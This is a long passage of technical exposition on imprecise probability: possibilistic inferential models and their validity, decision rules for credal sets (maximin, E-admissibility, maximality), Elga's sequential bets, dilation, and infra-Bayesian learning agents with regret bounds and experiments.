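Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, works through the case of a single measurement x with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The fit gets worse as θ moves away from x, so the contour is the probability of an error at least as large as the gap between them:

π(θ) = P(|Z| ≥ |x − θ|), where Z has a standard normal distribution.

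Suppose x is 1.5. The table compares this contour with the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior. That posterior is a normal distribution centred on 1.5.

| Claim about θ | Probability, flat prior | Belief to possibility |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 1 |
| 0 or below | 0.07 | 0 to 0.13 |
| not between 0 and 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1 |
| not between 1.4 and 1.6 | 0.92 | 0 to 0.92 |

Both methods give the same 95% interval, from −0.46 to 3.46. They differ most in the last row. The Bayesian is 92% sure that θ is more than 0.1 away from the measured value, simply because the range within 0.1 of that value is narrow. The inferential model gives this claim no belief, because the claim excludes the value that best fits the data.

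For the satellites, a relative position at distance d from the estimate has possibility exp(−d²/2σ²). Suppose the estimated miss distance is 5R, so the nearest colliding position is 4R from the estimate. When σ is 10R, a collision has possibility exp(−0.08), or 0.92, so the belief in safety is only 0.08, whereas the usual calculation gives a 99.6% probability of safety. When σ is R, the belief in safety rises above 0.999. The operator therefore becomes more confident as tracking improves, and the question stays open when tracking is poor.

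Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, apply the same idea to learning from experience in general. If twenty explanations fit the evidence equally well and an agent gives each a probability of 5%, it must be 95% sure that the truth is among the first nineteen, although nothing in the evidence favours them over the twentieth. If it instead gives each a possibility of 1, its belief that the truth is among the first nineteen is 0. This is a good argument when the 5% stands for ignorance, but 95% would be right if someone had picked the true explanation by rolling a twenty-sided die.

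They also revive an objection from the philosopher Karl Popper. One theory says that all swans are white, and another says that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. If someone looks for swans only in Raleigh, finding white ones will never change the ratio between the two theories' probabilities. That hardly seems a defect, since both theories predict white swans there.

### What validity guarantees

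Validity limits how often a method errs over repeated use, if the statistical model is right. With a valid method, at most 5% of satellite pairs on a collision course will get a belief in safety above 0.95. This doesn't mean that a particular pair with a belief of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being safe, or that 95% of the pairs with such a belief are safe. The share that are safe also depends on how common collisions are.

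The difference can be large. If one pass in 10,000 is a collision, a valid method can still give "collision" a belief above 0.95 in up to 5% of the safe passes, which is about 500 false alarms for each real collision. Martin defends trusting the method in a single application with reasoning that follows the statistician Ronald Fisher. If a claim gets a possibility so low that a true claim would rarely get it, it is reasonable to infer that the claim is false. That reasoning ignores how often such claims are true. It is easiest to defend when nobody knows how often they are, and the 2025 review assumes that nobody does, although Martin grants that complete ignorance is probably rare in practice. Some versions of the method use partial prior information, but most of the theory described here assumes there is none.

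For any fixed data, the beliefs are also safe to use as buying prices in Walley's sense. This doesn't cover sequences that include bets made both before and after the data.

### The cost in power and computation

Validity alone is easy to achieve. A method that gives every uncertain claim a belief of 0 and a possibility of 1, whatever the data, never errs, but it is also uninformative. The question is how informative a valid method can be.

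In the normal example, the inferential model's belief that θ is above 0 reaches 0.95 only when the measurement reaches 1.96, while the flat-prior probability reaches 0.95 at 1.64. If θ is really 2, the belief reaches 0.95 in 52% of cases and the probability in 64%. A contour designed only for lower bounds would remove this difference, but it would never assign any belief to an upper bound on θ.

The loss of precision disappears in large samples. Martin and Jonathan Williams proved that, under the usual regularity conditions, the contour approaches one based on a normal distribution with the smallest variance that standard theory allows. In small samples, many valid methods may be available, and there may be none that is best everywhere. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, proposes a common measure for comparing them. Its simplest form is the area under the contour,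 which equals the average length of the confidence intervals over all confidence levels. By this measure, the contour in the normal example is the best of those that treat all locations alike. The ranking can change with the penalty and with the scale on which θ is measured.

Unknown quantities that are not themselves of interest, called nuisance quantities, reduce precision further. Martin reanalyses Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants to estimate the average difference in height, with the spread of the differences as a nuisance quantity. Taking the highest contour over all possible spreads is valid but gives needlessly wide intervals. Ranking candidate values of the average difference directly gives narrower intervals, identical to those of the standard t-test. As the number of nuisance quantities grows, this second method stays valid but becomes less precise, and statisticians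 have found remedies only case by case.

Computation is a more common obstacle. The direct method simulates many data sets for each candidate value and counts how many fit that value no better than the real data do. With 1,000 simulations per candidate and 100 candidates per unknown, one unknown requires 100,000 simulated data sets and three require a billion. Martin has developed a faster method that approximates the contour's level sets with ellipsoids. When applied to the breakdown times of 20 machines, it gave almost the same result as the direct method.

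As a compromise for people who want a probability distribution, Martin's 2026 paper derives one from the contour, chosen so that its 95% region is also a 95% confidence region, and likewise at every other level. Because this distribution is additive, it can't keep all the other guarantees. In the normal example it is the same as the flat-prior answer, which still assigns 92% probability to "not between 1.4 and 1.6".

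Combining inferential models also takes extra care. Cella (2026) shows in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* that the standard ways of merging possibility measures don't in general preserve validity, even after the result is rescaled to peak at 1. If two independent studies each give the true value a contour of 0.05 or less 5% of the time, the smaller of the two contours is that low 9.75% of the time, and their product is that low 20% of the time. Cella therefore treats the merged curve as a new ranking and calibrates it again before rescaling it. For the smaller of two independent contours, this means replacing 0.05 with 0.0975. If the studies may depend on each other in unknown ways, the correction has to allow for the worst case, and doubling the smaller contour is always enough. The average of two independent contours falls to 0.05 or below at the true value only 0.5% of the time,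 so averaging without recalibration wastes much of the evidence.

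## How can an agent decide and learn with a set of probabilities?

An agent with a credal set still has to choose one action and revise the set when it learns something. Both are harder than with a single distribution, because the best action can differ from one distribution in the set to another, and new information can make the distributions differ more.

### Three decision rules

Three rules for choosing with a credal set have come up so far. Maximin permits the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution. Walley's rule, usually called maximality, permits any option that no single other option beats under every distribution.

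Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example in which all three disagree. The probability of an event H is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the agent has three options:

| Option | Utility if H | Utility if not H | Expected utility | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet on H | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality |
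| bet against H | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| sure thing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | maximin, maximality |

Maximin picks the sure thing because 0.4 is more than 0.25. E-admissibility rejects it because at least one of the two bets is worth 0.5 or more, whatever the probability of H. Maximality permits it because neither bet beats it under every distribution. The bet on H is worth less than 0.4 when the probability of H is below 0.4, and the bet against H is worth less than 0.4 when that probability is above 0.6.

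Maximality looks too lenient here only because the agent can't toss a coin. If it could use a fair coin to choose between the two bets, the toss would be worth 0.5 under every distribution, and maximality would reject the sure thing as well. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality agree if the credal set is closed and the agent can choose any random mixture of its options.

Ties aside, maximin selects one option, whereas the other two rules can leave several. Levi applied further tests to the remaining options, such as comparing their worst cases, but that doesn't help here because the two bets have the same lowest expected utility. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that under severe uncertainty, ruling out some options may be all that rationality can do. A program still has to act, so its designer has to decide how it picks among the options that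 are left.

### Elga's two bets

None of the three rules leads an agent into an ordinary Dutch book. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an agent strictly prefers each of several bets to not betting, the bets can't add up to a sure loss. But an agent can also miss a sure gain, and Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this shows rational agents must have precise credences. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you in advance that both are coming:

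| | If H | If not H | Expected value if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet 2 | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

Suppose an agent's credal set puts the probability of H anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent learns nothing about H between the two offers. Each bet's lowest expected value is negative, so a maximin agent that evaluates each bet separately refuses both and gives up a guaranteed $5. E-admissibility and maximality also permit both refusals, because refusing bet 1 is best if H has a probability of 0.8, and refusing bet 2 is best if it has a probability of 0.1.

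An agent with a precise credence never refuses both bets. It accepts bet 1 if its credence in H is below 0.6 and bet 2 if its credence is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions.

The argument still has supporters. A 2026 forum post, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, summarises the paper and uses its argument to dismiss the worry that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer one action over another, since that worry relies on imprecise probabilities.

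### Can an imprecise agent avoid refusing both?

A maximin agent avoids the problem if it looks ahead. It knows that if it accepts bet 1, it will also accept bet 2, because holding both guarantees $5, while bet 1 alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If it refuses bet 1, it will also refuse bet 2. Its first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts bet 1. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes the argument. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that looking ahead works for any range of probabilities, provided the agent is sure that it will remember its first choice, keep the same beliefs about H and go on following maximin.

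Under the other two rules, an agent that looks ahead may still refuse both bets, because these rules permit it to accept or refuse bet 2 whether or not it accepted bet 1. Chandler questions whether this is irrational, since each decision settles only one bet and the agent never gets to choose between "both bets" and "neither bet". That is true, but the agent knew that both offers were coming, and it still ends up $5 worse off than it could have been.

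One could add a rule that forbids the pair of refusals. Elga considers several.

The simplest rule is to bet as if the probability of H were the midpoint of the interval, here 0.45, which makes both bets acceptable. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to the agent. If the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

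Another idea is that refusing bet 1 should narrow the agent's beliefs to the distributions under which refusing was right. These give H a probability from 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent then accepts bet 2. Elga's seemingly decisive objection is that, under this rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without having learned anything about the weather.

A more promising idea is to keep the agent's beliefs unchanged and have it plan over the whole sequence. An agent that refuses bet 1 would plan to accept bet 2 and then follow that plan. Alternatively, it could count a sequence of choices as permissible only if a single distribution in the set supports every step. Refusing both bets would fail this test because it would require a distribution that gives H a probability of at least 0.6 and also at most 0.4.

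Elga objects that such agents no longer judge each choice by their present beliefs and what they care about. Suppose Sally, who cares only about money, is offered bet 2 after refusing bet 1. In a second case, she is offered only bet 2. Her beliefs about H and the possible payoffs are the same in both cases, yet on this proposal she must accept bet 2 in the first case and may refuse it in the second. Elga says that if she loses nothing by breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

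Elga is right that planning makes past choices matter, but this does little harm here. Under E-admissibility and maximality, Sally's present beliefs permit her either to accept or to refuse bet 2, so following her plan never requires her to act against those beliefs. Chandler's defence of refusing both bets doesn't apply to a designer who is deciding how a program will respond to a whole sequence of offers. The designer can choose between accepting both and accepting neither, and accepting both is plainly better. The program then only has to remember which offers it has turned down.

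The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

### Dilation

Plans become harder to defend when the agent learns something between its choices. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler. The two outcomes are independent. The agent has no idea who will win the fight, so the boxer's chance of winning, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. A witness then tells the agent only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

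The probability of heads and a win for the boxer is q/2, and the probability of tails and a win for the wrestler is (1 − q)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever q is, so

P(heads | agree) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q.

The agent's probability for heads was exactly 1/2, and now it is anywhere from 0 to 1. If the witness had said that the coin and the fight disagree, the probability of heads would have been 1 − q, which also ranges from 0 to 1. This widening, which happens whichever answer the witness gives, is called dilation.

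The philosopher Roger White thinks that dilation counts against imprecise probabilities, because the message seems irrelevant to the coin when the agent knows nothing about the fight. But the message is irrelevant only if q is exactly 1/2. If the agent were sure that the boxer would win, for example, "agree" would prove that the coin landed heads. An agent that doesn't know q can't tell how strong the evidence is or which side of the coin it favours.

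White also argues that an agent that knows its probability for heads will soon be "0 to 1" should already have that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible messages lead to different credal sets, even though both give heads the same interval. For example, a distribution that gives q a probability of 0.9 will give heads a probability of 0.9 after "agree" and 0.1 after "disagree". Each message has a probability of 1/2, so the average is still 0.5, as it is for every other distribution in the set.

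Dilation therefore seems reasonable as a change of belief. But it makes the width of an interval an unreliable measure of how much evidence the agent has, since the agent knows more after the message than before.

### When free information is unwelcome

Dilation causes more trouble when the agent has to act. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with precise credences never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides. With the information, the agent can choose the best option for each possible finding instead of one option for all of them, and the average of these best results is at least as high as the average result of any one option.

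Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning $3 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) uses the same stakes in an example with urns. Without the witness's message, the bet is worth $1. A precise agent that thinks q is 0.9 would bet after "agree", when the bet is worth $2.60, and decline after "disagree", when it is worth −$0.60. The two messages are equally likely, so the agent expects to make $1.30 if it listens.

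A maximin agent would also accept the bet before hearing the message. But after either message, the bet's lowest expected value is −$1, so the agent would decline. If it looks ahead, it can see that listening will leave it with nothing, whereas betting without hearing the message is worth $1. So it should be willing to pay the witness up to $1 to keep quiet.

This is odd because any single distribution in the set, used alone, makes the message worth at least as much as silence. Bradley and Steele explain that this holds only if the same distribution also determines the later choice, but the agent knows that the maximin rule will determine it. They compare the agent to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he would do when he heard the sirens.

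Maximality and E-admissibility are less extreme. Both rules permit an agent that listens either to bet or to decline after each message. On the distribution where the boxer is certain to win, listening could be worth −$0.50, $0, $1 or $1.50, depending on what the agent does after each message. Paying a few cents for silence is worth slightly less than $1, so neither choice clearly beats the other. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits the agent to accept free information, though it sometimes also permits the agent to pay to avoid it. They think this is the best that a theory of imprecise probabilities can do, and that it is good enough as long as avoiding information is never the only permitted choice. Maximality is better than maximin, but an agent that may pay to avoid information is still hard to recommend.

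### Preferences that change as planned

Before receiving a message, the maximin agent would plan to bet on heads whichever message arrives, but after either message it declines the bet. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the same inconsistency in a prediction problem. For example, suppose two thirds of a factory's parts are sound, and each part has a red or blue dot whose connection with soundness is unknown. An inspector has to guess whether a part is sound and wants to minimize the worst-case chance of error.

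Before looking at the dot, the inspector's best plan is to guess "sound" whatever its colour, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing the dot, the inspector must treat every probability from 0 to 1 that the part is sound as possible, and the best protection against the worst case is to guess by tossing a coin. The inspector knows in advance that seeing either colour will cause this change of mind.

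Grünwald and Halpern explain the change by imagining a bookie who chooses a distribution from the credal set to hurt the agent. The original plan is the best defence if the bookie chooses before anyone sees the dot, but tossing a coin is best if the bookie chooses afterwards and so can adapt to the colour. An agent that updates its whole credal set and then applies maximin behaves as though the bookie chose afterwards.

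### Three ways out

**Commit to the plan.** The agent chooses its responses to every possible message in advance and keeps to them. This seems right for the coin and the parts, since neither the boxer's chances nor the meaning of the dots depends on what the agent happens to see. But it asks more of a maximin agent than Elga's bets asked of Sally. After hearing "agree", the agent has to accept a bet that its own rule, applied to its present beliefs, tells it to decline. It may also be hard to work out the plan. Ignoring the new information was best in both examples, but Grünwald and Halpern show that in a version of the Monty Hall problem, the best plan is neither to ignore the information nor to update on it in the usual way. (Infra-Bayesianism, the subject of the next section, builds the plan into the update itself.)

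**An agent can restrict its credal set.** The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition called rectangularity. Suppose we build a distribution by taking the probabilities of the possible messages from one member of the set, and the probabilities given each message from any member, possibly a different one for each message. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution we can build this way. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with such a set, any choice that is best by the maximin rule after the message was also part of a best plan beforehand.

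Requiring a rectangular set may force the agent to discard what it knows. In the coin example, one distribution makes heads certain after "agree", and another makes heads certain after "disagree". A rectangular set must also contain their combination, under which heads is certain from the start. Likewise, it must contain a distribution under which tails is certain. The agent is now consistent, but only because it no longer believes that the coin is fair, so it declines a good bet from the beginning. For the factory parts, the smallest rectangular set contains every distribution, so the inspector loses the knowledge that two thirds of the parts are sound.

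**An agent could change its update rule.** Dempster's rule, for example, keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 after either message. But Gong and Meng point out that it also gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2 of winning, whichever message arrives, although the agent has learned nothing about either fighter. The rule can also expose an agent to a sure loss, as in Walley's example of the random-number device.

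Another proposal is to drop any distribution that made the evidence very improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions it in connection with credal sets that learn nothing from data. Dropping distributions this way would not help with the coin, because every distribution in the set gave "agree" a probability of exactly 1/2.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead adds degrees of confidence about the probabilities themselves. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level implies a confidence in heads that effectively doesn't dilate. This result relies partly on a conjecture. The agent also needs grounds for its higher-level confidence, and the same problem arises for distributions over probabilities.

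### The precise agent's advantage

An agent with a single distribution has none of these problems. It takes at least one of Elga's bets, never pays to avoid free information, and still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. It does all this with ordinary updating and expected utility, without a special rule for sequences of choices. This is an advantage for an agent that acts over many steps, and probably the best practical argument for precise credences.

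The advantage holds only if the agent updates by conditional probability, maximises expected utility, and expects to go on doing both. The information must also be free in Good's sense, meaning that having it doesn't change the value of the outcomes. Learning who committed the murder in a detective novel isn't free in this sense if you were about to read the book.

More importantly, Good's theorem concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the precise agent had no good reason for giving the boxer a 90% chance, and the boxer in fact had no chance. Then "agree" means that the coin landed tails, and "disagree" means heads. The agent bets on heads after "agree" and loses $1, and it declines the bet after "disagree", when it would have won $3. If it listens to the witness, it loses 50 cents on average, although it expected to make $1.30. If it had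 ignored the witness and simply bet on heads, it would have made $1 on average.

A precise agent that gave the boxer a 1/2 probability of winning would have treated the message as irrelevant and bet on heads either way. It would have made $1 on average, whatever the boxer's real chances, which is the most any plan can guarantee. Grünwald and Halpern note that cautious plans often match the choices of some precise agent in this way. But the distribution that gives the cautious plan can change with the payoffs, and Ellsberg's bets on the urn show that no single distribution can reproduce maximin's choices in every problem.

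## Does infra-Bayesianism help an agent that cannot model its world?

The precise agent in the last example lost money because it was badly wrong about the boxer. Experience normally corrects such mistakes. If an agent gives the true description of its environment any probability above zero, its predictions will converge to what happens. But this guarantee does not hold under non-realizability, where none of the hypotheses the agent considers is the true one.

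### Confident and wrong

Suppose an agent believes that a coin comes from the factory in the earlier forecasting example, so the coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. The agent starts by giving each value a probability of 1/2. Every head triples the odds in favour of 3/4 and every tail divides them by three, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 3^(h − t) to 1.

In fact the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will usually differ by more than ten, and a difference of ten is enough for the agent to favor one hypothesis over the other by 59,049 to 1. The agent is then almost certain of a false hypothesis, and which one depends on chance. If heads are ahead, it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth 50. More tosses don't help, because the gap tends to grow, and if the other side later takes a large enough lead, the agent becomes almost certain of the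 other false hypothesis.

An agent that considered every possible bias would do well with this coin, but it could still meet a coin whose tosses depend on one another, or an opponent who reacts to its forecasts. Adding more hypotheses cannot guarantee that one of them is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states. The world also contains the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can describe the agent completely.

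Other agents cause the same difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H itself. If Alice's learning strategy is outside H, Bob faces an opponent he had ruled out.

A false model can still be good enough, and engineers often rely on such models, but they come with no guarantee of good performance. David Matolcsi gives an extreme example in the forum post *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*. An agent predicts a string of bits, and all its hypotheses are finite-state machines, which are devices with a fixed amount of memory. The actual string has a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above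 1) and a 0 everywhere else, so every fourth bit is 0. Yet an agent can learn successfully under all its hypotheses and still get every bit of this string wrong. No finite-state machine produces the string for long, so a habit of failing on it barely worsens the agent's performance under any of its hypotheses.

### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) presented a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One of Kosoy's examples is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives this claim probability 1, whatever it implies about the odd-numbered bits, which can be too complicated for the agent to compute. If the agent averaged the distributions in the set, it would again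 be making definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits.

The agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, but it judges each one by its worst case. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, a plan with payoff f is worth

the sum over i of wᵢ × (the lowest expected value of f in Cᵢ).

Matolcsi pictures a malevolent being called Murphy, who knows the agent's whole plan and wants it to fail, but has to obey some law. The agent's task is to learn the law. For the coin, the law might be that the chance of heads on each toss is between 1/4 and 3/4. A fair coin obeys this law, and so does a coin whose chance of heads keeps changing within that range. An agent that relied on the law would pay at most 25 cents for a ticket on heads. It would therefore refuse to pay 75 cents, but it would also turn down the ticket at 40 cents, which is a good bet on a fair coin.

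### Keeping the value of excluded branches

An agent that used only credal sets would still have the problem in the example of the coin and the fight, where a maximin agent plans to bet on heads but declines after either message. Kosoy and Appel therefore add to the belief state a record of what the plan would have earned if the agent had observed something else.

An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Neither λ nor b is negative. If f is the payoff of each history, the affine measure values f at

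λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and it values f at the lowest figure that any of them gives. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. (The full theory also allows some measures with negative parts. Whether all this goes beyond credal sets is a matter for the next section.)

When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

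(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL keeps the probabilities of the histories in L and drops the others, without rescaling the remainder to sum to 1. Since g is the payoff under the agent's plan, λμ((1 − L)g) is what the plan would have contributed in the histories that L excludes. This rule adds that amount to the constant, whereas ordinary conditioning discards it.

In the example of the coin and the fight, q is the boxer's unknown chance of winning, and the witness says whether "heads" and "the boxer won" agree. To avoid negative numbers, add $1 to every payoff, so that a bet on heads pays $4 or nothing and declining pays $1. The agent has four plans:

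- Betting after either message is worth $2, whatever q is.
- Declining after either message is worth $1.
- Betting only after "agree" is worth 2q + 0.5, which can be as low as 50 cents.
- Betting only after "disagree" is worth 2(1 − q) + 0.5, which can also be as low as 50 cents.

The best plan is to bet regardless of what the witness says. Now the witness says "agree". The remaining histories have probabilities q/2 for heads and (1 − q)/2 for tails. In the excluded histories, the plan would have won $4 with probability (1 − q)/2, so b is 2(1 − q).

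| Boxer's chance q | Constant b | Bet: 4 × q/2 + b | Decline: 1 × 1/2 + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value | | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent bets, as it planned. Without b, the lowest values would be 0 for betting and 0.5 for declining, so it would decline. Including b changes the choice because a bet after "agree" does worst when the boxer has no chance, which is when a bet after "disagree" would have done best. After "disagree", the calculation is the same with q and 1 − q swapped.

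A final step rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change the ranking of the options. If the infradistribution has only one member, b adds the same amount to every option, and the rule leads to the same choices as Bayesian updating.

The update makes the agent follow through on its plan, but the agent still has to choose that plan by comparing whole plans before the first message arrives. If it had planned to decline after "disagree", b would be 0.5 for every q. After "agree", betting would then have a lowest value of 0.5 and declining would be worth 1, so the agent would decline and end up with the worse of the two consistent plans. The update's advantage over simply committing to a plan is that the agent doesn't have to overrule its own decision rule later.

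### What such an agent can learn

Infra-Bayesian learning guarantees are more modest than Bayesian ones. Suppose the agent predicting the square-free string has hypotheses that fix some bits and leave others to Murphy, including the law "every fourth bit is 0". Matolcsi shows that if the agent learns successfully under all of them, it must eventually get at least a quarter of the bits right. The string has a 0 at every fourth bit, so Murphy, bound only by that law, could show it to the agent. If the agent did worse than a quarter, it would do worse than someone who guessed 0 on every fourth bit, and so would not have learned successfully under the law.

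The agent might not get the fourth bits right. It could always guess 1 and be correct about 61% of the time. Matolcsi is only moderately satisfied with this, but Kosoy replies that overall success is what counts, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to predict.

Researchers measure such learning by regret. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a reward. In the robust version, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set. On each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it, and chance produces the outcome. Let V* be the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The regret over T rounds is

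T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The shortfall is measured against what the true hypothesis guarantees, not what the best choice would have earned in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because, in some robust multi-step problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

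*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved the first bounds for this setting, showing that regret grows like √T for a broad class of problems with linear structure. Appel and Kosoy then extended the theory to decisions in general. They defined a quantity that measures how much reward a learner must give up to tell hypotheses apart, and showed that it largely determines whether regret can stay below T raised to some power less than 1. Their method also needs good forecasts, which it gets from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic, an error the first bettors can miss. For example, if an arm really pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't conflict with the true hypothesis "this arm pays at least 0.7". The market sets its odds so that the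 bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning and neither kind of error can persist.

For tasks with several steps and finitely many states, this improved the best known growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, but the method isn't computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for a special case where the arms and outcomes are points in two balls. Each hypothesis in this case is a set of linear equations that connect an arm to its possible average outcomes.

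The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has reason to think possible. It plays the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls clearly outside. It is therefore optimistic about which law holds and pessimistic only about outcomes within that law. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. In the first version, the learner played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and regret grew like T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, with a method that stops as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be about 1,000 instead of 10,000.

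Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm for a known law is easy but learning the law is hard.

Agnostic learning is a competitor to infra-Bayesianism that makes no assumption about the environment and tries only to match the best strategy in a given list. This works for short lists, but regret grows with the square root of the list's length, and for many infinite lists no method succeeds. In related work, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) applies partial hypotheses to plain prediction by letting a hypothesis allow several labels for the same case.

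### Agents that others can predict

Newcomb's problem is a standard test for agents in a world that contains predictors. The agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000, whatever the second box holds, but agents that take only the second usually end up with much more money.

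In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent can't simulate the predictor, so its hypothesis lets the predictor do anything. Kosoy adds a clause giving the agent infinite utility if the prediction ever proves false. If the predictor never errs, no observation will contradict this clause. The agent plans for the worst case, which can't be a false prediction, so it acts as though the prediction will be right and takes one box. In a later version, a false prediction instead leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossibility. Matolcsi finds the clause somewhat contrived, but likes the idea that an agent could learn from repeated play whether it is facing such a predictor.

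The method works only if the prediction can be tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the second one empty because it expects the agent would take both if the second were full. The agent then never sees the second box full, so it can't prove the predictor wrong. Kosoy accepts this limit in the AXRP interview and treats testability as a condition for a problem to be fair.

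### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent stores only the corners of its infradistribution. This is enough because the update turns straight lines into straight lines, so it never creates new corners. When they gave the agent a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

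They then gave it two arms whose chances of paying out could change on every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. Its regret could be at most 0.3 per round, when arm 1 would have paid 0.7 on average and arm 2 paid 0.4. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one corner of the allowed range, and one that chose arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 per round. These agents are a weak baseline, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

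In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right with probability α. Taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and α from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated policies and let the prediction depend on them. An agent with a single probability distribution for each policy could do the same.

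The most informative experiment used two arms, one that gave a reward with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7. The agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The comparison included greedy Bayesian agents, which choose the arm with the highest expected reward, and Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling, which draw a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act as if it were true.

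| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
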